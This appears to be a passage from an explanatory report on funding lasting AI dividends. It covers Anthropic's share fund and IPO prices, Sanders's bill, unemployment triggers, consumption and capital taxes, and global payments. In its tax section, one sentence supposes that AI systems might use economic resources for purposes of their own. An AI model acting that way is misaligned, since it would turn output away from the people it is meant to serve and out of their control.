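Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the company's stock market filing, which gives more detail. Anthropic had contributed 846,840,960 shares to a wholly owned subsidiary. Its board can add up to 2% of the company's shares each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the initial public offering price of $83. The first two milestones are therefore $124.50 and $186.75. The price must close above a milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so the first addition could not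 come before spring 2027.

The board may also decide to add nothing to the fund. Until it approves a governance structure, it decides what the fund pays out, and it can sell or donate the shares. In October the company had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Nobody outside the company could yet claim a payment. The fund has no independent body to bargain for the people it is supposed to help, which was also true of OpenAI's nonprofit when it gave up the profit cap.

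### Three weeks of share prices

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The table shows what the fund's 846.8 million shares would have been worth at later prices. For comparison with the other plans, the last column assumes that Anthropic paid out 5% a year to US residents, which it has not promised to do.

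| Date | Share price | Value of the fund's shares | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $70.3 billion | $10 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $94.4 billion | $14 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $82.3 billion | $12 |
| 20 November | About $86 | $72.8 billion | $11 |
| Lowest price the following week | $73.85 | $62.5 billion | $9 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $90.1 billion | $13 |
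| 4 December | About $120 | $102 billion | $15 |

The first-day prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the next day's from Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026). The shares first fell below the offer price on 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports the low and the rebound on 30 November. By 4 December the price was about 45% above the offer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

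Anthropic's shares fell 34% from their first trade to their low in little more than a week, then gained over 60% by 4 December. Newly listed shares often fluctuate sharply, and a fund that held many companies would be less volatile. But AI companies' shares can fall together, and Anthropic's fall was part of a wider decline in technology stocks. If Sanders's $7 trillion fund lost 34% and did not recover, the full payout would fall from about $1,030 to $680 a person.

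Sanders's bill would make payouts fall more gradually by basing them on the fund's average market value. If the average covered three years and the fund lost half its value in one of them, the payout would fall from $1,030 to about $860, then to $690 and finally to $515. Averaging would give households time to adjust, but if the companies stopped paying dividends during the slump, the fund would have no cash to distribute because it could not sell shares. Sanders says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would lose no investment because it would not have paid for the shares, but households that had come to rely on the payment would lose income.

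### A dividend that waits for job losses

Amodei's support for a basic income depends on how much work AI displaces. A law could include that condition by starting an AI dividend only when unemployment, wages or employment reached a set level. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a similar trigger for recession payments, which would go to everyone when the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low in the previous year.

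An automatic start would remove the need for a vote in the middle of a crisis, when a single senator might block it. It would also avoid paying for a problem that might never occur. But the unemployment rate could miss the damage people fear from AI, because it counts only jobless people looking for work. In a labour force of 170 million with 6.8 million unemployed, the rate is 4%. If five million workers lost their jobs and gave up looking, the rate would rise only to 4.1%. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would be a better measure, though it would still miss workers who moved to worse-paid jobs.

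A trigger based on recent change would also be a poor way to decide when payments stop. If unemployment rose from 4% to 8% and stayed there, the lowest rate of the previous year would eventually be 8% too. Payments would then end even though the jobs had not come back, unless a separate rule continued them. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but legislators would have to choose it before they knew how AI would affect the labour market.

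If AI replaced workers profitably, the shares in a public fund would probably rise in value as people lost their jobs, and the fund could pay more when they needed it. An ordinary recession that began with a crash in AI shares would also trigger payments, but while the fund was losing value. Until the first payment, the law would have no recipients to defend it, and a legislature could repeal it without taking money from anyone.

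### Objections to public ownership

Opponents of Sanders's bill regard it as expropriation, since shareholders would lose half of their property without compensation. The bill is framed as a tax, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use but not for money it collects in tax. A court might still decide that a 50% levy on shares is a taking. DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas AI companies belong to private investors. Sanders answers that the public supplied the knowledge in the models. That is a reason to pay the public for the material, but it does not by itself establish that the public should receive half the company.

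The effect on investment is a stronger objection to this particular bill. Besides taxing existing companies once, which cannot undo past investments, the bill would tax each new company when it reached $200 million in yearly AI sales. Future investors would therefore face a permanent tax on success. Suppose a fund can put $100 million into a start-up, with a one in fifteen chance that its stake will grow to $2 billion and otherwise a total loss. The stake is worth $133 million on average, so the investment is attractive. If the tax took half the stake, the average would fall to $67 million and the fund would put its money elsewhere. A company with sales of $199 million would also have a strong reason to stop growing. Critics quoted by The Center Square, a news site, predicted that American firms would fall behind competitors and move work abroad. The bill's rules against moving a legal home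 would not stop founders from starting new companies in other countries.

A donated 5% stake avoids most of these problems because the companies consent, but the government would still be regulating companies it partly owns, a conflict Abdullahi (2026) raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. As DeHaven notes, the government also buys from these firms, taxes them and can prosecute them. A regulator might hesitate over a safety rule that would reduce the value of the government's own shares. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), Ethan Zuckerman suspects that this is part of the appeal for the companies, and argues that they may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Giving up 5% would be a reasonable trade for OpenAI in return for that protection.

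The conflict would be worse if households received the dividend. Under Sanders's plan, a rule that lowered AI share prices by 10% would eventually cost a family of four about $410 a year. Voters could then have a personal reason to oppose safety rules, as Alaskans had a reason to oppose spending their fund's earnings. Through this policy feedback, voters protecting their payment would also protect the companies' profits. Sanders expects the opposite, because his commission could use its votes to slow AI down without a new law. The outcome would depend heavily on who sat on the commission.

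The bill raises a worry about political control, because a president whose party held the Senate could choose the majority of a body with half the votes in every large AI company. The congressional list and the limit of four members from one party would restrain the choice, but four of the seven members are enough to win a vote. A fund without voting rights would reduce this danger, as would one that followed Norway in owning small stakes in thousands of companies. Neither would give the public the power to stop harmful projects, and Sanders considers that power the main reason for the bill.

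### Who could stop the payments

The earlier cases suggest that a payment is more likely to last if it has no end date, rises with prices, costs no more than the income that funds it, and doesn't need a yearly vote. None of the proposals meets all four conditions.

| Plan | Yearly payment per resident at a 5% payout | Who could stop or reduce it | Main risk in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | $1,030 if nothing goes to services | Congress, in any year | Companies stop paying dividends |
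| 5% of OpenAI | $6 | Depends on a law nobody has written | The stake shrinks in value |
| Trump's partnership | No stated amount | The president and Congress | No stated rule |
| Anthropic's fund | $15 at the price on 4 December, but no payment promised | Anthropic's board | The board can wait or give less |
| Dividend with a labour-market trigger | Depends on the law | Congress, most easily before it starts | The trigger may fire as the fund falls |

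Sanders's bill protects the fund's capital better than it protects the payments. The ban on selling shares would stop politicians from draining the fund the way Venezuela's politicians drained theirs, at least until Congress changed the law. But according to Roll Call, the bill only authorises yearly appropriations of 5%. Congress would still have to release the money and divide it between households and services, as Alaska's legislature does. The payment would also follow AI share prices rather than consumer prices, and those shares might rise much faster than inflation for years and then lag behind it.

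The size of the payment creates a political problem that better drafting cannot remove. A yearly payment of $6 is too small for recipients to notice, let alone defend, while a fund large enough to pay $1,000 would take half of some of the world's richest companies. Those companies would fight the law before anybody received a cheque, and Sanders says they are already difficult to negotiate with because they spend against opponents in elections. A stake between those extremes might meet less resistance, but at a 5% payout, 20% of all the companies in his estimate would yield only about $410 a person.

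Another option is to give people the shares directly. In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, Stanford objects that all the current proposals leave the shares with the government. Divided equally among residents' accounts, Sanders's $7 trillion would give each person about $20,600 in shares, and a 5% stake in OpenAI would give each $125. Congress would find it hard to take these shares back, because every voter would see the loss. But account holders could still lose money in a crash, and people short of money might sell early, as many Mongolians sold their coal shares. A ban on sales would prevent early selling, but account holders would then depend on company dividends, as Sanders's fund would.

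## Where AI profits differ from oil revenue and emergency borrowing

A government that taxed large AI profits, or owned shares in AI firms, could pay a dividend every year without borrowing. The US stimulus cheques during the pandemic added to the public debt, so Congress had to decide to borrow again for each round. Politicians would also find it harder to describe AI dividends as temporary relief if lost jobs did not come back. Both differences would make a lasting transfer easier, provided the profits appear and the government can collect a share of them.

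### Profits that can move abroad

If an oil company leaves Norway to avoid its 78% tax, the oil stays and another company can pump it. An AI firm can build its next data centre in another country and may be able to report its profits there too.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell expects automation to make capital even more mobile. Factories run by robots would not need skilled local workers, so they could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space. Fast growth would also speed up the movement of capital to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has $100 million of equipment in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing equipment in place but invests all new returns in the other country. The low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about nine years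 if capital earns 5% a year, but within one year if it earns 100%.

Governments could agree on a common tax, but each would gain by undercutting the rest. They could also tax land and minerals, which cannot move, but Trammell puts natural resources at only about 5% of world income.

Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, that workers would pay much of a tax on investment returns through lower wages, even if every country adopted it. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn 4% after tax. With a 20% tax on returns, a project has to earn 5% before tax, so nobody builds a data centre that would earn 4.5%. Workers then have less equipment to work with and earn less. The argument does not apply to windfalls, which Norway's oil tax mainly targets, but in AI it is harder to tell a windfall from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

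A public fund that owns shares in AI firms avoids part of this problem. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company does business or moves. The risk that firms will move therefore makes transfers funded by yearly taxes on them harder to sustain, but it matters much less once a fund owns the shares.

### Labs, chipmakers or users

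Alaska and Norway knew which companies would earn the oil money, but it is still unclear who will earn the most from AI. So far the largest profits have gone to a chip designer, Nvidia, which made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), and Anthropic made its loss on revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). An extra 20% tax on these quarterly profits would have raised $13 billion from Nvidia and nothing from the two labs.

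The labs have also promised much of their future revenue to suppliers. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion of computing commitments, most of which the company cannot cancel.

This pattern could change if rivals start selling equally good chips. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, which studies ways to share AI's gains, expects the gains to spread across labs, cloud providers, chipmakers and ordinary companies that replace staff with AI. Competition could also pass the gains to customers as lower prices. Patients would benefit from a cheap and accurate diagnosis, for example, but a fund holding AI shares would earn nothing from it.

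A fund that owned a small part of every large company, as Norway's does, would not have to guess which ones will profit from AI. It would still miss gains that went to customers or to private start-ups. Because it is uncertain who will receive the gains, the income that funds a dividend is unpredictable, especially for a fund that holds only a few AI labs.

### Taxes for an economy with less work

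Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask which taxes would still work if AI reduced labour's share of income. In their model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of national output, is

maximum revenue = s ÷ (1 + εs)

where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how much people cut their work when take-home pay falls. The table sets ε at 0.5, so that a 10% fall in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%.

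| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

US taxes raise about 25% of national output. If labour's share of output fell to 30%, a wage tax would need to take 87% of wages to raise about the same amount. If it fell to 10%, even a 100% wage tax would raise too little.

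Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving to taxes on consumption. People pay these taxes whether they live on wages, dividends or the sale of shares. With a 25% consumption tax, someone who sells $1 million of AI shares can buy $800,000 worth of goods. They lose the same 20% whether they spend the money now or in ten years, so the tax gives them no reason to save less. If the government pays out the revenue equally, people who spend less than average receive more than they pay in tax. Replacing all current US taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%.

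A consumption tax also reduces the problem of mobile firms, because a country can charge it where the customer lives. Korinek and Lockwood would use existing value-added or sales tax systems to tax AI services sold to the public. They would mostly avoid taxing robots or computing power used in production while people remain the main consumers, because such taxes discourage useful investment.

This approach stops working if most of the output never reaches human consumers. A few owners might already have everything they want and reinvest the rest, or AI systems might use the resources for purposes of their own. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing the capital itself, which they compare to harvesting a growing tree. If the government takes too much, there will be less to take later, but if it takes too little, people alive now go without. In the simplest version of their model,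 the best rate depends only on how much people prefer money now to money later, and is about 4% of the capital a year. Capital that grew by 20% a year before the tax would still grow by about 15%. Under another standard assumption about preferences, the best rate is about 11%. These are estimates of how much a government should take, and because the model leaves out capital flight, it can't be used to judge whether a government could collect that much.

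Shifting to consumption taxes would make a lasting dividend easier to fund while people still do most of the spending. But voters would see the tax every time they bought something, and a party that promised to cut it could be popular even if most people got more back in dividends than they paid in tax.

### Payments large enough to live on

Most of the earlier transfers topped up wages, but if AI displaced workers permanently, a transfer might have to replace their wages. The table compares the largest US payments with the approximate median pay of a full-time worker in the same period. It includes payments from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which, according to Yelizarova, pays each member $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue.

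| Payment | Yearly amount per person | Share of median full-time pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend, 2022 | $3,284 | 6% |
| Three stimulus cheques, single adult | $3,200 | 6% |
| Eastern Band of Cherokee dividend | $6,000–$12,000 | 10–19% |
| $600 weekly unemployment supplement, if paid for a full year | $31,200 | 61% |

Only the unemployment supplement came close to replacing a wage, and it stayed at that level for four months. Payments in poorer countries were larger relative to local pay. Brazil's R$600 a month equalled 57% of the minimum wage in 2020, and an Iranian family of four received a similar share, but neither payment stayed that large.

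Paying every US adult the median full-time wage, now roughly $62,000 a year, would cost about $17 trillion, more than half of national output. But an economy in which AI did most of the work would probably produce far more. If output tripled, the same payments would cost less than a fifth of it. Yelizarova adds that AI could make many goods cheaper, so smaller payments would go further. High taxes and generous payments might discourage work, but that would matter less if employers needed few workers.

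It is hard to predict whether a larger payment would last longer. By Campbell's reasoning, a large payment should have strong defenders, but its failure would do far more harm. Most Iranian families had other income when their payment lost nine-tenths of its value. A family that lived on the payment alone could not survive a loss like that, or even the year-to-year swings in Alaska's dividend.

### Defending payments without the power to strike

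In all these cases, the economy still needed most adults to work. Trammell and Ho set out the worry that ordinary people depend on this need for protection. Industrial economies needed large numbers of literate workers living close together in cities. These conditions also helped workers organise, and they could strike if the elite refused them political representation. If robots do the work, striking would not halt production. Huang and Manning add that governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, as Moss argued about oil states.

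Trammell and Ho think this view may be too pessimistic. Almost every rich country already makes large payments to people whose work employers do not value highly, including elderly, disabled and destitute people. Rich people can also hold one another to paying taxes without pressure from poorer people. If one of them evades tax, the taxes of the others fund the courts that force the evader to pay. This arrangement could last indefinitely, although Trammell and Ho understand why people would want a stronger guarantee.

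Pensioners are an imperfect comparison because they worked and paid contributions, and most workers expect to draw a pension themselves one day. People without such a claim have done worse. In Greenstein's comparison of US programmes, cash welfare and unemployment insurance fared worst.

The earlier cases suggest that votes, such as Brazil's 2022 election and Alaska's 1999 ballot, did more than strikes to protect payments and the funds behind them. Elections could do the same in an automated economy if the people who controlled the machines respected the results. Iran's government needed people to crush the protests of early 2026, but Trammell warns that a state with a robotic army could suppress a revolt without any popular support.

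Albrecht doubts that labour will lose all its value. For that to happen, either machines would have to become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to keep growing without limit, so that wages became a tiny part of total income. AI equipment may lose 30% of its value each year as better models appear, and savers might want another 3% for waiting. Capital would then keep growing only if each new machine earned at least 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that, the growth would stop, perhaps with labour's share of income at 30% or 40%. Workers would then have less bargaining power than now, but they would still have some.

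If people lost the ability to strike, payments would be harder to defend. How much harder would depend on whether elections still constrained governments, and none of the cases can show that.

### How much control people have over the capital

Trammell and Ho rank schemes by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces their income, because a promised income may not be safe. The table lists the schemes from least control to most and adds the nearest case for each.

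| Scheme | What people control | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | OpenAI's profit cap |
| Universal basic income | Votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms | Iran's monthly payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same, plus the state's votes as a shareholder | Alaska's fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Mongolia's coal shares |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus devices that can shut down machines they own | None |

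A kill switch would let people stop production as strikers do now. Trammell and Ho admit the idea may sound cartoonish, and they use it mainly to show how far control could go. A hacker or blackmailer with access to the switches could shut down a power station.

The state might hand out capital, rather than pay cash and let people buy shares, for three reasons. Many people given cash would save too little or invest badly. Widely held capital could also protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, a benefit that individual buyers have little reason to consider. Finally, a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot reach.

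In the earlier cases, more control did not reliably produce a more lasting income. Alaska's legislature cut the dividend although the state owned the fund. Individual ownership makes an income harder for a legislature to cancel, but owners can lose it by selling their shares, as many Mongolians did. Yelizarova describes a worse result in Russia, which gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people knew little about markets and needed cash, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a small group became very rich. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme after a large public education campaign, but its economy was also more stable.

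### Sharing assets early or waiting

Huang and Manning argue that governments should spread assets and skills before AI displaces many workers. They expect large payments to win political support only after the labour market has collapsed. By then, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid taxes, and other people may have too little power to demand a share. Their main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans and helped many of them build wealth. For AI, they suggest public investment funds, bonds that pay citizens a dividend, and cheap access to AI tools. A haulage company might also give shares to the public, including some to the drivers it replaced, in return for permission to run driverless lorries.

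Korinek and Lockwood support early public shareholding because it works as insurance. The shares would probably rise in value if AI replaced workers and wage tax revenue fell. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people keep their jobs and the government keeps that revenue.

There is also a reasonable case for waiting. A government that buys shares now may overpay or choose firms that fail, and Yelizarova concedes that buying early requires knowing where the value will end up. If Albrecht is right that labour will keep a substantial share of income, heavy taxes on capital could hurt workers for decades to prevent something that never happens. Acting once a crisis begins may not be too late, either. Yelizarova notes that countries built public schools, pensions and labour laws in response to the upheaval of industrialisation, without planning them in advance.

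A government cannot simply wait for the winners to appear and then tax them heavily, because investors who expect the state to seize their gains later will invest less now. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains that a tax on existing fortunes cannot change the saving decisions that created them, so in theory a government could take everything once people had finished saving. Before anyone has saved, a well-known theorem puts the best tax on capital at zero. Real governments always act somewhere between these two points.

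In the resource cases, Alaska and Norway made their main choices before most of the oil money arrived, while Mongolia's parties used the same early period to promise money they did not have. Acting early therefore makes a lasting transfer easier if the government sets a rule for sharing income or buys a broad range of shares at a fair price, but harder if politicians announce an amount before they have the money.

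### A dividend across borders

Most leading AI firms are in the United States and China, but AI could displace workers everywhere. Yelizarova cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion going to developing countries outside China. Many poor countries have grown by using cheap labour to make goods for export. If robots became cheaper than those workers, companies could move factories back to rich countries, and the poor countries would lose both jobs and tax revenue.

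Yelizarova therefore proposes a global dividend, a regular payment that would eventually reach every person. A worldwide fund would hold shares in companies that profit from AI, and governments might add money from taxes on capital. Yelizarova argues that everyone has a claim because AI firms built their systems on public data and centuries of shared knowledge. If the firms want broad exemptions from copyright law, the public could ask for an income in return. The payments would start in the poorest communities and expand as the fund grew.

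The plan would cost much less if it started small. A dollar a day for the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would cost $292 billion a year, a little more than Nvidia would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. A dollar a day for everyone in the world would cost about $3 trillion a year.

None of the earlier cases tests payments from a global fund. Each cash transfer came from a government that could tax, borrow or sell its own resources, and went to people living under that government. A global fund could not tax anyone, and most recipients could not vote in the countries where the AI firms are based. Of the earlier cases, only OpenAI's profit cap was meant to benefit all of humanity, and its intended beneficiaries could not enforce it. Foreign aid has a similar weakness. When the United States closed most of its aid agency's programmes in 2025, the people abroad who lost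 help had no vote on the decision.

Borders therefore make it much harder to provide a lasting transfer to people outside the few countries where AI firms are based. Their governments could still tax the AI services that residents buy, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, without depending on the generosity of foreign firms or governments. But this tax would raise the least money in the poorest countries, where people have little to spend and most need the help.
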